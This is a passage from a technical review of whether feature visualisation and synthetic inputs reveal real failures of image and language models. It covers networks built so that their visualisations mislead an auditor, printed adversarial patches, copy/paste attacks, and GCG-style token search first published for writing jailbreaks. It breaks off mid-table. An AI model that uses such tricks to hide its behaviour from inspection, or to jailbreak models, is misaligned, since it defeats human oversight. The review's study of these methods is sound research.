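| Zimmermann and colleagues, 50 per group | nine strong | 60% | 67% | 66–67% |

In the occlusion task, only the group without reference images differed significantly from the others. Two of the experimenters also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants.

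The effects are smaller in the occlusion task partly because people can do fairly well at it without knowing anything about the unit. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible is correct 63% of the time. The two options were also closer in activation. Borowski and colleagues took their two photographs from opposite ends of the unit's activation range, whereas the occlusion task used two copies of one photograph, and the position of the squares sometimes made little difference to the activation. Accuracy tended to be higher when the difference was larger.

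The tasks also test different knowledge, which may explain why photographs lost their advantage. A person who wrongly believes that an eye detector responds to whole dog faces will still choose the right one of two unrelated photographs, because the eyes come with the face. The same mistake can lead to a wrong answer when a square covers only the eyes. People can learn from photographs what tends to accompany a feature, and that was enough for the easier task. However, synthetic images did not show the predicted advantage on the harder task either.

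*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people can score above chance on the two-photograph task without recognising the feature. Its control experiment replaced the strongly activating reference photographs with ones from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, apparently because they could rule out one of the photographs by its resemblance to the weakly activating references. The 82% and 92% are therefore less impressive than they look. This effect probably doesn't explain the gap between them, because photographs also beat synthetic images when Borowski and colleagues showed only strongly activating references.

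A test about photographs may give photographs an unfair advantage, but Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how a network behaves on natural inputs. That seems right for everyday use. However, their reference and test photographs both came from ImageNet, whereas people proposed synthesis to find faults that no available photograph triggers.

### Different routes to the same output

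People might fail to learn from a synthetic image because it is hard to read. A more serious possibility is that the network processes synthetic images differently from natural ones. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) first showed that this can happen, by building networks that do it.

Suppose a network has a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to donuts. They added a small classifier E, which outputs 1 for a natural image and 0 for a synthetic one, and a new unit A that in essence computes

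A(x) = max(0, D(x) − k·E(x)) + max(0, F(x) − k·(1 − E(x))),

where k is a very large number. On a photograph, E is 1, the donut term drops to zero, and A equals F. On a synthetic image, the feather term drops out and A equals D. Feature visualisation starts from noise and passes only through unnatural images, so the optimiser sees D at every step and draws a donut. Yet A responds to feathers in every photograph that E classifies correctly, and E was right 99.49% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues installed this circuit throughout the last layer of Inception-V1 and could make the units display each other's images, or the Mona Lisa, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

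Their other method, which needs no classifier, relies on synthetic images usually activating a unit far more strongly than any photograph. They added a component whose output stays at zero until the activation exceeds the highest value seen on natural images. In one layer of a ResNet-50, all 512 units then produced nearly identical visualisations, with no change in the network's accuracy. A developer could in principle use such tricks to mislead an auditor, provided the developer can alter the network freely and the auditor's method stays fixed. Geirhos and colleagues wanted to establish that a unit's visualisation can be completely unrelated to its behaviour on photographs, and they don't claim that such deception is likely.

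They then looked for a similar separation in an ordinary Inception-V1. For each class, they synthesised an image that maximised the class's output, and recorded the activations that it and various photographs produced in every layer. They measured how similarly two images ranked a layer's activations, and put the result on a scale:

similarity = (s_syn − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff).

Here, for example, s_syn compares a synthetic cat with photographs of cats, s_same compares photographs of cats with each other, and s_diff compares photographs of different classes. A score of 1 means the synthetic cat resembles a photographed cat as much as another photographed cat does. A score of 0 means it resembles a photographed cat no more than a photographed pizza does.

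The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third, near the output that the optimiser had been maximising. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation "does not explain how neural networks process natural images". They accept that synthetic images may differ from natural ones in low-level detail, but they expected more similarity in the middle layers, where units respond to things like parts of objects.

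That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the measurement supports. Photographs of aeroplanes share skies and runways as well as wings, so a synthetic image that showed only the wings would score lower even if the network used only wings. To show that the causes differ, one would have to alter particular activations and see which ones the output depends on. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) describes a check of this kind for attribution tools, whose altered images can also produce the right output through the wrong activations. The check combines a measure of how similar the activations are with a separate intervention to find which features support the output. Still, a score near 0 across most of a network is a bad sign, and one would expect it if the optimiser had produced the output through different activations from those that natural images cause.

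### What a maximum can and cannot reveal

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what a perfect visualisation could guarantee. They treated a unit as a function f that gives every image an activation between 0 and 1. The investigator receives the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with those values, f_max and f_min, and must use them to predict f(x) for other images.

Someone who ignored the pictures and always guessed (f_max + f_min)/2 would never be wrong by more than half the function's range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that no way of interpreting the pictures can guarantee a smaller maximum error. The result holds for arbitrary functions, neural networks (including trained ones) and even functions that only increase.

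For example, suppose two units each take a single input x, and both rise from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1. One stays close to 0 until x reaches 0.99, and the other climbs almost to 1 by x = 0.01. Their maxima and minima are identical, but at x = 0.5 one is nearly off and the other nearly fully on, so any single guess based on those extremes will be badly wrong for at least one of them. The extremes don't even guarantee a correct answer about whether a unit's response f(x) is nearer the top or the bottom of its range. A guarantee requires strong extra knowledge, such as that f is a straight line in a single variable. For the top-or-bottom question, knowing that f can't change faster than some low limit is also enough.

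The theorem concerns the worst case over all functions of a given type and all possible images, including noise. Trained units are evidently not worst cases, because people who saw synthetic images predicted their responses better than chance. The same limit applies to photographs, since an arbitrary function's activations on any finite list of them would not determine its activations on other images. The theorem is also about describing a unit, whereas someone searching for failures may need only one input that causes a failure. It does rule out treating a visualisation as proof of how a unit behaves in general. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend using visualisations to explore a network, always alongside other methods, but not to confirm a claim about it.

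### Making synthetic images look natural

The two human experiments and the comparison of activations all used Olah's method, which did no better than chance in the trojan survey. Their results may not hold for the better methods that exist, most of which use a stronger prior (a built-in assumption about what images look like).

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, noticed that on modern networks Olah's method produces far more fine, high-frequency detail than photographs contain. Besides its strength, or magnitude, each wave in an image has a phase, which is where its peaks fall. Their method, MACO, fixes the magnitudes r at the average for ImageNet photographs and lets the optimiser change only the phases φ:

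x = F⁻¹(r·e^{iφ}),

where F⁻¹ adds the waves up into a picture. People recognise objects mainly by phase, so the optimiser keeps control of the part that matters most to a viewer.

In a version of the occlusion task with 174 participants and three classifiers, people who saw MACO images predicted the network's behaviour significantly better than people who saw Olah's images. The latter group did no better than people who saw neither. This is the best evidence that a stronger prior can improve people's understanding of the network as well as the images' appearance. But no group saw photographs, so the experiment doesn't show whether MACO closes the gap that Borowski and colleagues found.

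Later work has mostly measured how legible the images are. VITAL (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until the activations in several layers have a similar distribution to those from a set of real photographs, rather than maximising an activation. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, identified the intended class for 67% of VITAL's images of a ResNet50's classes, compared with 13% for MACO's and 69% for real photographs. The 58 participants in a study also rated VITAL's images higher and described them more accurately.

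Such scores depend heavily on the set-up. Görgün and colleagues report that the ResNet50 assigned the intended class to only 29% of the MACO images made for it, whereas Fel and colleagues had found that six other classifiers recognised 82% to 97% of the MACO images made for a related network.

Other methods use diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise from it step by step. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, aim to sample images from

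q(x) ∝ p(x)·exp(β·s(x)),

where p(x) is the probability of x among natural images, which the diffusion model approximates, s(x) is the activation of interest, and β sets how strongly to favour it. At each step their method, EnergyDPS, pushes the picture slightly towards a higher activation. They tested it on 100 SAE-style latents from DINOv3, a recent vision network. Four people, who did not know which method had made which images, rated how clearly each set expressed a shared idea on a scale from 1 to 4. EnergyDPS averaged 2.92, against 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer, which searches for a text prompt that makes a diffusion model produce activating images.

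The latents have no known correct labels, so these ratings cannot show that people identified the right ideas. Colin and colleagues give a reason to worry that they did not. They showed participants a MACO image, nine photographs and heatmaps for each feature, and asked them either to click where the feature would appear in a new photograph or to describe the feature. Among six networks, participants were most confident in their descriptions of features from DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, but they were worst at locating those features and agreed least about what they were.

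### Which details come from the prior

Once an image looks natural, it becomes hard to tell what the network contributed. Suppose a unit responds to fur and an image generator produces a furry dog with a face. The face may be there because the unit also responds to faces, or because the generator's training photographs rarely showed fur without one. Fel and colleagues and Görgün and colleagues both raise this problem with learned generators, and Fel and colleagues describe the two contributions as "impossible to disentangle". That seems too pessimistic for a single detail, because an investigator can remove the face and measure whether the activation falls, although this test requires someone to suspect the face first.

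Zhou and colleagues showed that different images can activate a latent about equally. They guided a diffusion model with both the latent's activation and CLIP's measure of how well the picture matched a fixed caption. Across four pictures, the activation stayed between about 16 and 18 while the caption score rose from 4 to 41, and the content changed markedly. The caption largely determined which picture appeared. A method that searches only over text prompts has a related weakness, since it may miss a feature that is hard to put into words.

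Simpler methods also have this problem. Zhou and colleagues point out that using the usual penalty λ·r(x) amounts to assuming that natural images follow a distribution proportional to exp(−λ·r(x)). If the penalty favours smooth pictures, smoothness in the result is weak evidence about the network. The starting point can matter too. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) describes a method for visualising features inside diffusion models that starts from an image already steered towards the feature, rather than from noise.

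Making synthetic images more natural also lowers the activation they produce. When Fel and colleagues removed the random cropping and noise that MACO applies during optimisation, the target output more than doubled, from 5.05 to 11.7, but the images became less natural by both of their measures. They warn that an image may have to depart from natural statistics to reveal a spurious feature that the network relies on. Zhou and colleagues likewise concede that a natural-image prior can miss "non-natural but model-relevant evidence".

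Losing patterns that no camera would record may be acceptable to someone looking for failures in ordinary use, but it would be a mistake where an attacker could supply those patterns. VITAL's prior is more restrictive, because it depends on a particular set of photographs. In the case of the fork trojan, if the reference photographs of cicadas came from a clean collection, hardly any would contain a fork, and matching their activations would push the optimiser towards a convincing cicada and away from the fork. The resulting image would look more natural than one from an older method, but it would not reveal a fault that real photographs can trigger.

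## Tests of whether failures found with synthetic images occur with real ones

When a synthetic image makes a classifier fail, researchers can check whether photographs make it fail too. They have done this in several ways, which differ mainly in how much of the final input is real. The least demanding test uses a photograph that contains the synthetic picture itself, while the most demanding uses the synthetic picture only as a search query and requires the model to fail on ordinary images from the web.

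### Printed patches

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, introduced the generator-based patches that later did best in the trojan survey. They wanted each patch to look like some recognisable thing other than the target class, because a picture of a fly that makes a network answer "fly" reveals no fault. While optimising the patch a to fool the network, they therefore also minimised

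λ₁·TV(a) + λ₂·F(a) + λ₃·H(a) − λ₄·L(a).

TV(a) is the penalty on speckle described earlier. F(a) is large if a network trained to spot generated images classifies the patch as fake, and H(a) is large if a second classifier spreads its confidence over many classes. L(a) is large if that second classifier gives the target class a low probability, so subtracting it rewards patches that don't resemble the target.

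The experimenters made 100 of these patches for a ResNet50, selected the ten that worked best digitally, and printed them. They photographed each one next to nine objects, including a banana, a toaster and a pair of jeans, all of which the network had classified correctly without a patch. With a patch in view, the network's confidence in the target class averaged 31%, more than half of what the same patches achieved digitally. The effect varied widely between photographs, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points. The average was still far higher than the 0.24% the experimenters got when they used small photographs of the target class as digital patches.

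The result shows that these failures don't depend on exact pixel values that a camera would lose. This matters for attacks, since an attacker can print a patch and put it anywhere they like, but the experiment shows very little about ordinary use. Choosing the best ten of 100 patches is reasonable for studying attacks, because an attacker would do the same, but a typical patch would probably do worse.

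A synthetic patch may fool a network through what people see in it, such as coloured balls that make the network mistake a bee for a fly, or through a hidden motif. To find out which, Casper and colleagues looked for things in their synthetic patches that resembled natural objects, then pasted photographs of those objects into other photographs, which they call a copy/paste attack. The coloured balls looked like a traffic light, so they added one to a photograph that the network had classified as a bee with 55% confidence. The network then classified it as a fly with 97% confidence.

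That example is a favourable one. For most of the attacks, the experimenters tried up to ten natural pictures, and they showed results for the six of 50 source photographs on which the target's confidence rose most. They describe the evaluation as a proof of concept. A later paper from the same group reported that one of the four attacks they presented, meant to get traffic lights classified as flies, did not cause the intended error.

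They also made ordinary feature visualisations of the fly class and found little in them that resembled a traffic light, probably because a traffic light is evidence for a fly only when the picture already contains a bee. The patches could reveal this because the optimiser had trained them on photographs of bees.

### Natural pictures chosen by hand

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) introduced the idea of testing an interpretation by pasting in a natural picture. They ran a million ImageNet training photographs through Inception-V1 and recorded the activations at one random position in each. They grouped similar activations and ran feature visualisation on the average of each group. The resulting activation atlas is a kind of map of what a layer represents. Because it starts from those photographs' activations, it shows only what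 the photographs contain.

Carter and colleagues looked for faults by comparing pairs of similar classes and finding groups that favoured one class over the other. One group that favoured "great white shark" over "grey whale" seemed to respond to a shark's teeth and pink mouth, but also to the red stitching on a baseball. When the researchers pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network classified the image as "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it classified the image as "baseball".

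They then tried sets of ten patches on 1,000 training photographs of the original class. The patches changed the network's answer to the target class in about two out of five photographs, and in about half when the experimenters chose the best corner and the most effective size. A patch might work just by covering part of the whale, so they compared each attack with a patch of random noise. They warn that some comparisons between classes reveal no such patches, that many of the images in an atlas do not lead to one, and that they tested only one model.

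The atlas for frying pans and woks showed something like noodles on the wok side, and Carter and colleagues suspect that the training set had more pictures of noodles in woks than in frying pans. According to OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases*, noodles in the corner of the picture fool the network 45% of the time, while some other patches succeed up to 93% of the time. The baseball is the stronger attack, but the noodles deserve more attention because people do fry noodles in frying pans, whereas whales and baseballs rarely appear together. If the suspicion is right, the noodle patch points to a fault that would also occur with real photographs, which could be tested by photographing a frying pan full of noodles.

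### SNAFUE, step by step

In these studies a person had to look at synthetic images, guess what they resembled and find suitable pictures. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) automated this work in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*. Their method, SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings), was one of the nine in the trojan survey. An investigator might use it to find out what could make a ResNet18 mistake an envelope for a carton.

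1. The algorithm optimises 30 synthetic patches, each intended to make any photograph of an envelope come out as "carton" wherever the patch lands. A penalty discourages patches that look like cartons. The algorithm keeps the ten most effective.
2. It runs these ten patches and roughly 250,000 natural pictures through the ResNet18, and records the activations that each produces just before the output layer. This list of numbers is the picture's embedding.
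3. It gives each activation j in the synthetic embeddings a weight, w_j = max(0, 1 − c_j), where c_j is the standard deviation of that activation across the ten patches divided by its mean. An activation that all ten patches raise to a similar level counts almost fully, and one that varies wildly counts for nothing.
4. It measures how close each natural embedding u is to each weighted synthetic embedding v by their cosine similarity, u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 when the two lists are proportional. It takes the 300 natural pictures most similar to any of the synthetic patches, leaving out any picture for which the network ranks "carton" among its ten likeliest answers.
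5. It pastes each of the 300 at random positions into 50 photographs of envelopes, and keeps the ten that most increase the network's confidence in "carton".

A person then looks at the ten that remain and tries to identify what they have in common, which was cats in the case of envelopes and cartons.

The synthetic patches make the search practical. Pasting all 250,000 pictures into 50 photographs would take over 12 million runs of the network for each pair of classes, whereas pasting 300 takes 15,000. The natural pictures need to be embedded only once for all pairs.

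As a first check, Casper and colleagues used SNAFUE to look for every successful copy/paste attack on ImageNet classifiers that they knew of, nine in total, including three from the activation atlas. It found natural patches that worked for all nine, usually with features similar to those people had found by hand. The atlas attacks were on Inception-V1 and SNAFUE was searching a ResNet18, so at least some of these faults occur in more than one network, presumably because the networks learned from the same photographs.

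In their main experiments, Casper and colleagues tried to make the network mistake images of each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes for the five classes it most confused with that class. They also tried to make it classify ten kinds of clothing as ten traffic-related objects, such as fire engines, because people wear clothes and a vehicle that fails to recognise a pedestrian is dangerous. A patch's success rate here is the share of source photographs that the network assigns to the target class when the patch is present, minus the share it assigns to that class when the patch is absent.

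| | Similar classes | Clothing to traffic objects |
|---|---|---|
| Class pairs attacked | 5,000 | 100 |
| Natural patches kept | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Patches with a success rate of at least 50% | 3,451 (6.9%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Pairs where some patch worked on at least one photograph | 4,999 | 87 |

The bottom row is a weak test because ten patches and 50 photographs give 500 combinations for every pair, and in the first column the network was already prone to confuse the two classes. The row above is more informative. It shows that for about 19% of similar pairs, the best patch reaches a success rate of 50%.

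For comparison, Casper and colleagues cut patches from the middle of photographs of the target class and screened them in the same proportion. Of these, 10.4% reached the 50% mark. That is not much higher than SNAFUE's 6.9%, which is a better result than it first appears because SNAFUE's pictures were chosen partly for not looking like the target class to the network. But some of the successes are hardly errors. To make the network classify a hippopotamus as an Indian elephant, SNAFUE selected pictures of African elephants, which the filter had failed to remove. Casper and colleagues list this as a known failure of the method, along with sets of pictures that have nothing obvious in common and sets that have too much in common for anyone to tell which feature matters.

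The control also does not show how much the synthetic patches contributed. A comparison with 300 natural pictures chosen at random would have shown this. The synthetic patches may have contributed little, because screening more natural pictures improved the results, while varying the number of synthetic patches from 4 to 64 made little difference. Casper and colleagues suggest that the synthetic patches for a given pair are largely redundant. The reported success rates are probably also somewhat too high, since the algorithm selected its final ten patches using 50 photographs of the source class, and the rates appear to come from the same 50.

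In the clothing experiment, the synthetic patches usually fooled the network on more than half of the source photographs, but only one of the 1,000 natural patches that replaced them did. Casper and colleagues say that either SNAFUE or copy/paste attacks in general may be at fault. The right picture might have been missing from the collection, or it might have been there but not among the 300 nearest. Alternatively, the synthetic patches might work through something that natural pictures lack. In any case, an investigator who saw a synthetic patch make the network classify a cardigan as a fire engine would usually have been wrong to expect a natural object in the collection to do the same.

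### What remains artificial after pasting

A copy/paste attack combines two natural images into an unnatural one. The cat is pasted in as a square with its own background and lighting, and its size depends on the size of the square. In SNAFUE, the square covers about 15% of the photograph at a random position and may hide much of the envelope.

The network may have answered "carton" for any of several reasons. It may have learned that cats sit in boxes, which is the explanation Casper and colleagues give when they attribute the failure to bias in the dataset. The straight edges of the square may look like the edges of a box. Or the network may already have been unsure about the envelope, and covering it removed the remaining evidence. Only the first explanation predicts that the network will fail on a photograph of a cat lying on an envelope. Many different cats cause the error and most other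 pictures don't, which counts against the other two explanations, but testing the network on a few such photographs would be an easier way to settle the matter.

The pasted picture has a high f(x) and a p(x) of practically zero, much like the synthetic patch it replaced. But it gives a better description of the fault, because "cats on envelopes" names a set of scenes that do occur and that somebody can collect, which a swirl of colours does not. For some of the faults that SNAFUE found, the real scene is also common, as in the earlier example of a child on a tandem bicycle. Other faults involve less likely scenes. Black-and-white birds can make the network answer "killer whale", which Casper and colleagues attribute to the network representing the two in much the same way, but it is hard to imagine a bird filling 15% of a real photograph of some other sea creature.

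### DASH: synthetic images as search queries

*DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) uses real images without any pasting. It concerns vision-language models, which take an image and a text and reply in words. These models sometimes report objects that are not there. The pipeline asks a model "Can you see a leopard in this image?", or the same question about any of 380 objects, and searches for real images without that object to which the model answers "yes".

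First a language model writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might suggest the object without containing it. For each description, a diffusion model generates a picture x, and an optimiser adjusts the diffusion model's inputs for 25 steps to minimise

−log p_yes(x) − log(1 − p_det(x)).

Here p_yes(x) is the probability that the vision-language model answers "yes", and p_det(x) is a separate object detector's confidence that the object is present. Without the second term, the optimiser could succeed by drawing a leopard. The optimised picture can differ greatly from the description. One leopard search began with cracks and fissures in a rock and ended with a picture of beads.

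For each of the 50 pictures, the pipeline then retrieves the 20 most similar images from ReLAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images, which gives 1,000 candidates per object. It discards candidates for which the detector's confidence exceeds 0.1 and those for which the model correctly answers "no". For each remaining candidate, it retrieves 50 more neighbours, removes near-duplicates, applies both filters again and groups the results into clusters. A cluster is evidence that the model errs on a kind of image rather than a single odd picture. In the leopard case, the pipeline found a cluster of real photographs of beads.

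Augustin and colleagues also ran the pipeline with the 50 written descriptions as queries, without generating any pictures. This is a fairly direct test of whether synthesis helps. The table gives the number of real images found, with the number of clusters in brackets.

| Model tested | Written queries | Optimised pictures as queries |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 99,300 (1,892) | 221,700 (3,895) |
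| LLaVA-NeXT with Vicuna | 162,400 (3,632) | 252,000 (4,632) |
| LLaVA-NeXT with Mistral | 78,500 (2,001) | 133,800 (3,229) |

Searching with optimised pictures found between 1.6 and 2.2 times as many images as searching with written queries. The results were also less predictable. Written queries for "cello" found sheet music, an obvious association, whereas optimised pictures revealed that PaliGemma wrongly detects an apple in images of colourful wellington boots and a sausage in images of baobab trees. Some of the gain may come from searching with any picture, optimised or not, instead of a sentence, but that would not easily explain the odd clusters.

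This is the strongest evidence so far that synthetic images can lead to real failures, because nothing synthetic remains in the final result. But it depends on the detector. If the detector misses a leopard that is present, a correct "yes" is counted as a failure. Augustin and colleagues therefore checked ten random images for each object from the PaliGemma search with optimised pictures. The object was present in 5.2% of them and its presence was debatable in 7.8%, so about 87% were clear errors by the model. Most of the detector's mistakes involved a few objects, such as faucets.

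Finding these failures in real images required a large collection. Augustin and colleagues looked up the nearest neighbours of some of the failures in two standard datasets, with 80,000 and 1.7 million training images, and the model answered correctly on all the neighbours they show. This is consistent with the argument that tools limited to available data will miss faults, though the larger collection mattered as much as the synthetic images in overcoming that limit. The synthetic images were still useful for directing the search, since testing every image in the collection for every object is infeasible, according to Augustin and colleagues.

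The pipeline is designed to find errors, so the totals are not failure rates. They also don't give the share of optimised pictures that turned out to have real counterparts. An input to these models is an image together with a question, and although photographs of beads are common, hardly anyone shows a model beads and asks about leopards. The failure matters more where a program asks the same question about every image, for example to sort a photo library by animal.

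How often users see these errors can also depend on how they word the question. Augustin and colleagues asked each model 11 versions of the question about the images that had fooled it. The two LLaVA-NeXT models still wrongly answered "yes" about 80% of the time on average. PaliGemma's average was 72%, but its rate fell to 31% for "Is OBJ in the image?", where OBJ stands for the object's name. That wording resembles a question used in PaliGemma's training.

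Other models shared some of the failures. On average, the images fooled them between 11% of the time (Llama 3.2-VL) and 60% of the time (a model built on Vicuna and the image encoder CLIP). The rates for two sizes of Qwen2-VL, with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters in the language part, were almost equal at 19% and 18%. Images found through optimised pictures generally transferred slightly less often than those found through written queries, as expected if the optimiser exploits peculiarities of the model it is applied to.

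DASH can also miss real faults. If the model fails on a photograph with few neighbours in ReLAION-5B, the pipeline will not find enough of them to form a cluster, so it favours faults that many web images can trigger. That is mostly an advantage for someone interested in ordinary use, but it excludes rare natural inputs, which were one reason for building inputs artificially.

### Synthetic tests and natural performance across models

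All of these studies test whether a particular fault has a real counterpart. They don't establish whether a model that does better on a synthetic test will also do better in use, which is often what developers want to know. Suppose that classifier A fails on 100 synthetic patches and classifier B on 50, and that investigators find natural counterparts for 10 of A's faults and 40 of B's. All 50 counterparts are genuine discoveries, but B, which has the better score on the synthetic test, has four times as many known faults with natural inputs.

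In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) examined this second question by testing 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. Their synthetic changes were deliberate alterations of existing photographs. These included 38 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and simulated fog, as well as pictures redrawn in another style and photographs with small changes optimised to fool a classifier. Their natural changes came from seven sets of unaltered images, including a new collection gathered by the original ImageNet procedure, photographs of household objects in unusual settings, and frames from videos.

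A comparison like this has to allow for the fact that better classifiers do better on nearly everything. Taori and colleagues first plotted the accuracy of 78 standard classifiers on the ordinary test set against their accuracy on a changed one. The points lay close to a curve β, which gives the accuracy one would expect on the changed set from a classifier's ordinary accuracy. They then defined the effective robustness of a classifier f as

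ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is its accuracy on the ordinary set and acc₂ its accuracy on the changed one. A classifier that scores 76% on the changed set has nothing special about it if its ordinary accuracy already predicted 76%.

Measured this way, robustness to synthetic changes was at most a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones. The testbed contained 86 classifiers whose developers had taken specific steps to make them robust, and most of those steps gave no benefit on the natural datasets. Training on larger and more varied data was the main exception, though it did not help reliably. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes did 2.1 percentage points better than expected on the natural datasets, while one trained on 300 million images from Google did 0.2 points worse.

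In a partial exception, robustness to tiny artificial changes did carry over to tiny natural ones. Taori and colleagues tested classifiers that had been trained on photographs with tiny alterations optimised to fool them. The test used neighbouring video frames, which look nearly identical to people, and counted the worst answer in each group of frames. The classifiers did 6.7 points better than expected on one set of videos and 4.9 points better on the other. However, the training had also made them less accurate overall, and ResNet50s trained this way still scored lower on the frames than ordinary ResNet50s, by 8.5 points on the first set and 0.7 on the second.

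In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) reached a more favourable conclusion, which they said contradicted claims in earlier work. They built four new datasets of real images that differ in style, blurriness, geographic location, camera operation and other respects. They found that gains on artificial benchmarks can carry over to real changes, and that training on artificially altered images can help. One such training method, which they introduced, outperformed models trained on 1,000 times as much labelled data. But the methods that helped with changes in texture and fine image detail did not help with some other changes, such as geography, and no method helped consistently.

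Taori and colleagues say that transfer is often absent, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that it sometimes occurs. They disagree less than it seems, since both sets of results make sense if a synthetic test predicts performance on natural changes that resemble it. A classifier trained to cope with artificial blur is partly prepared for photographs from a shaky camera, but not for a street market in a country missing from its training photographs. A general claim about robustness averages over many kinds of natural change, so it would hide the cases where the resemblance is close.

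Neither study tested feature synthesis itself. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after fog is added, but a synthesised patch may not resemble anything, so scores on such patches are, if anything, likely to predict performance on natural images less well. The classifiers also date from 2020 or earlier. Vision-language models have since been trained on far larger and more varied datasets, and training on such data was the only approach that repeatedly helped in the study by Taori and colleagues.

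Real photographs can also make comparisons between models misleading if they were chosen because particular models got them wrong. ImageNet-A, one of the natural sets that Taori and colleagues used, consists of photographs that a ResNet50 had misclassified. Classifiers less accurate than a ResNet50 did hardly better than chance on it, while accuracy rose steeply among more accurate ones. This pattern results from how the set was made. Augustin and colleagues kept an image without the object in DASH-B, the benchmark they assembled from their discoveries, only if it fooled both Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama 3.2-VL. People then checked the images, leaving 1,341. GPT-4o-mini answered correctly on 77% of them and the 3-billion-parameter PaliGemma 2 on 41%, although PaliGemma 2 scored 97% on the comparable part of an older benchmark. The images and the errors are real, but the 41% is PaliGemma 2's accuracy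 on images selected because other models got them wrong.

If the faults that a search finds are typical of a model's real weaknesses, training the model on them should also help with images that the search did not find. Augustin and colleagues tested this by training PaliGemma further on up to 200 of the misleading images per object, together with 400 that did contain the object. Its accuracy rose from 56.4% to 68.0% on DASH-B, which consists of faults found by the same pipeline, although none of the benchmark's images were in the training set. Accuracy changed little on three benchmarks that other groups had built, going from 93.2% to 95.4%, from 79.9% to 80.2%, and from 87.2% to 86.4%.

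## Synthesising text and altering activations in language models

Most of the image methods rely on small changes, such as making a pixel slightly redder. A language model's input is made of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. There is no token halfway between "fork" and "spoon", so optimising text requires different methods. Realism is also a slightly different problem for text, because researchers can use a language model to measure how natural a text reads and make the search favour natural text from the start.

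### Searching over tokens

A language model first replaces each token with a list of numbers, the token's embedding. An optimiser can adjust these numbers in small steps, much as it adjusts pixels, but the result seldom matches a real token. *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) reports that rounding the adjusted numbers to the nearest token can leave the target with a low activation. Trying every text is also impossible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 2 × 10⁵⁶ different prompts of 12 tokens.

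Several current methods build on Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023 as a way of writing jailbreaks. GCG starts from some prompt t and uses the gradient to guess which single swap of tokens would help. The algorithm represents the token at each position as a long vector e, with a 1 in that token's place in the vocabulary and a 0 everywhere else. The estimated effect of replacing token a with token b is then

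f(t with b) − f(t) ≈ ∂f/∂e_b − ∂f/∂e_a,

where f(t) is the activation of the target on the prompt t (and no longer the probability of a failure, as in the earlier formulas). One gradient computation gives this estimate for every token at every position. The algorithm runs the model on a sample of the promising swaps, keeps the best, and repeats.

The gradient's estimate is reliable only for tiny changes, and swapping a token is a larger change than that. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) tested the estimate on 50 SAE latents of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Among the 1,024 tokens that the gradient ranked highest, the swaps that raised the activation came almost evenly from all ranks. The largest gains came disproportionately from the top ranks, however, so the gradient was noisy but still useful. Results also varied by chance, with repeated runs from the same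 starting prompt ending with activations that typically differed by 20% of the highest activation in the dataset. An investigator therefore learns little from a single run that finds nothing.

Without added constraints, GCG usually produces gibberish made up of mixed scripts, punctuation and word fragments, much as unrestricted feature visualisation produces images that look like static.

### Trading activation for fluency

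Thompson and colleagues extended GCG with a reward for fluency, meaning how predictable a text is to a language model. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO), looks for the prompt that maximises

f(t) + (λ/n) Σ log p_i.

Here n is the number of tokens in the prompt t, and p_i is the probability that a language model assigns to the i-th token given the tokens before it. The sum is over all the tokens, and log is the natural logarithm. Probabilities are at most 1, so the second term is never positive, and it gets closer to zero as the text becomes more predictable. The weight λ ≥ 0 sets how much predictability counts. With λ = 0 and a single prompt, EPO is the same as GCG.

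The average of −log p_i is the text's cross-entropy, and e raised to that power is its perplexity. A perplexity of 100 means that each token is, on average, about as hard for the model to predict as a random pick from 100 equally likely options.

No single λ suits every target, so EPO uses several at once. Thompson and colleagues kept eight prompts of 12 tokens, one for each of eight values of λ between 0.1 and 10. In each of 300 rounds, the algorithm made 32 variants of every prompt by swapping one token, which gave 256 candidates. For each λ, it kept the candidate with the highest score. Every 30 rounds, it discarded all but one of these prompts, because otherwise the search tends to get stuck.

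One of their targets was to make Pythia-12B, an open language model, continue a prompt with "grand". Here f(t) is the model's score for "grand" minus its score for the highest-scoring other token, so a positive value means "grand" is the most likely next token. The table gives four of the prompts they published. The values of λ are calculated from the published scores, and at each value the prompt beside it ranks above all the others on their list.

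| λ | Prompt | f(t) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Care Store of Broad Fair Holdings Kona, speaks during its | 4.87 | 1,481 |
| 1 | Retail Center retailer Tradewinds Kona, speaks during its | 4.23 | 211 |
| 3 | Retail Center, Tradewinds Kona, speaks during its | 3.48 | 115 |
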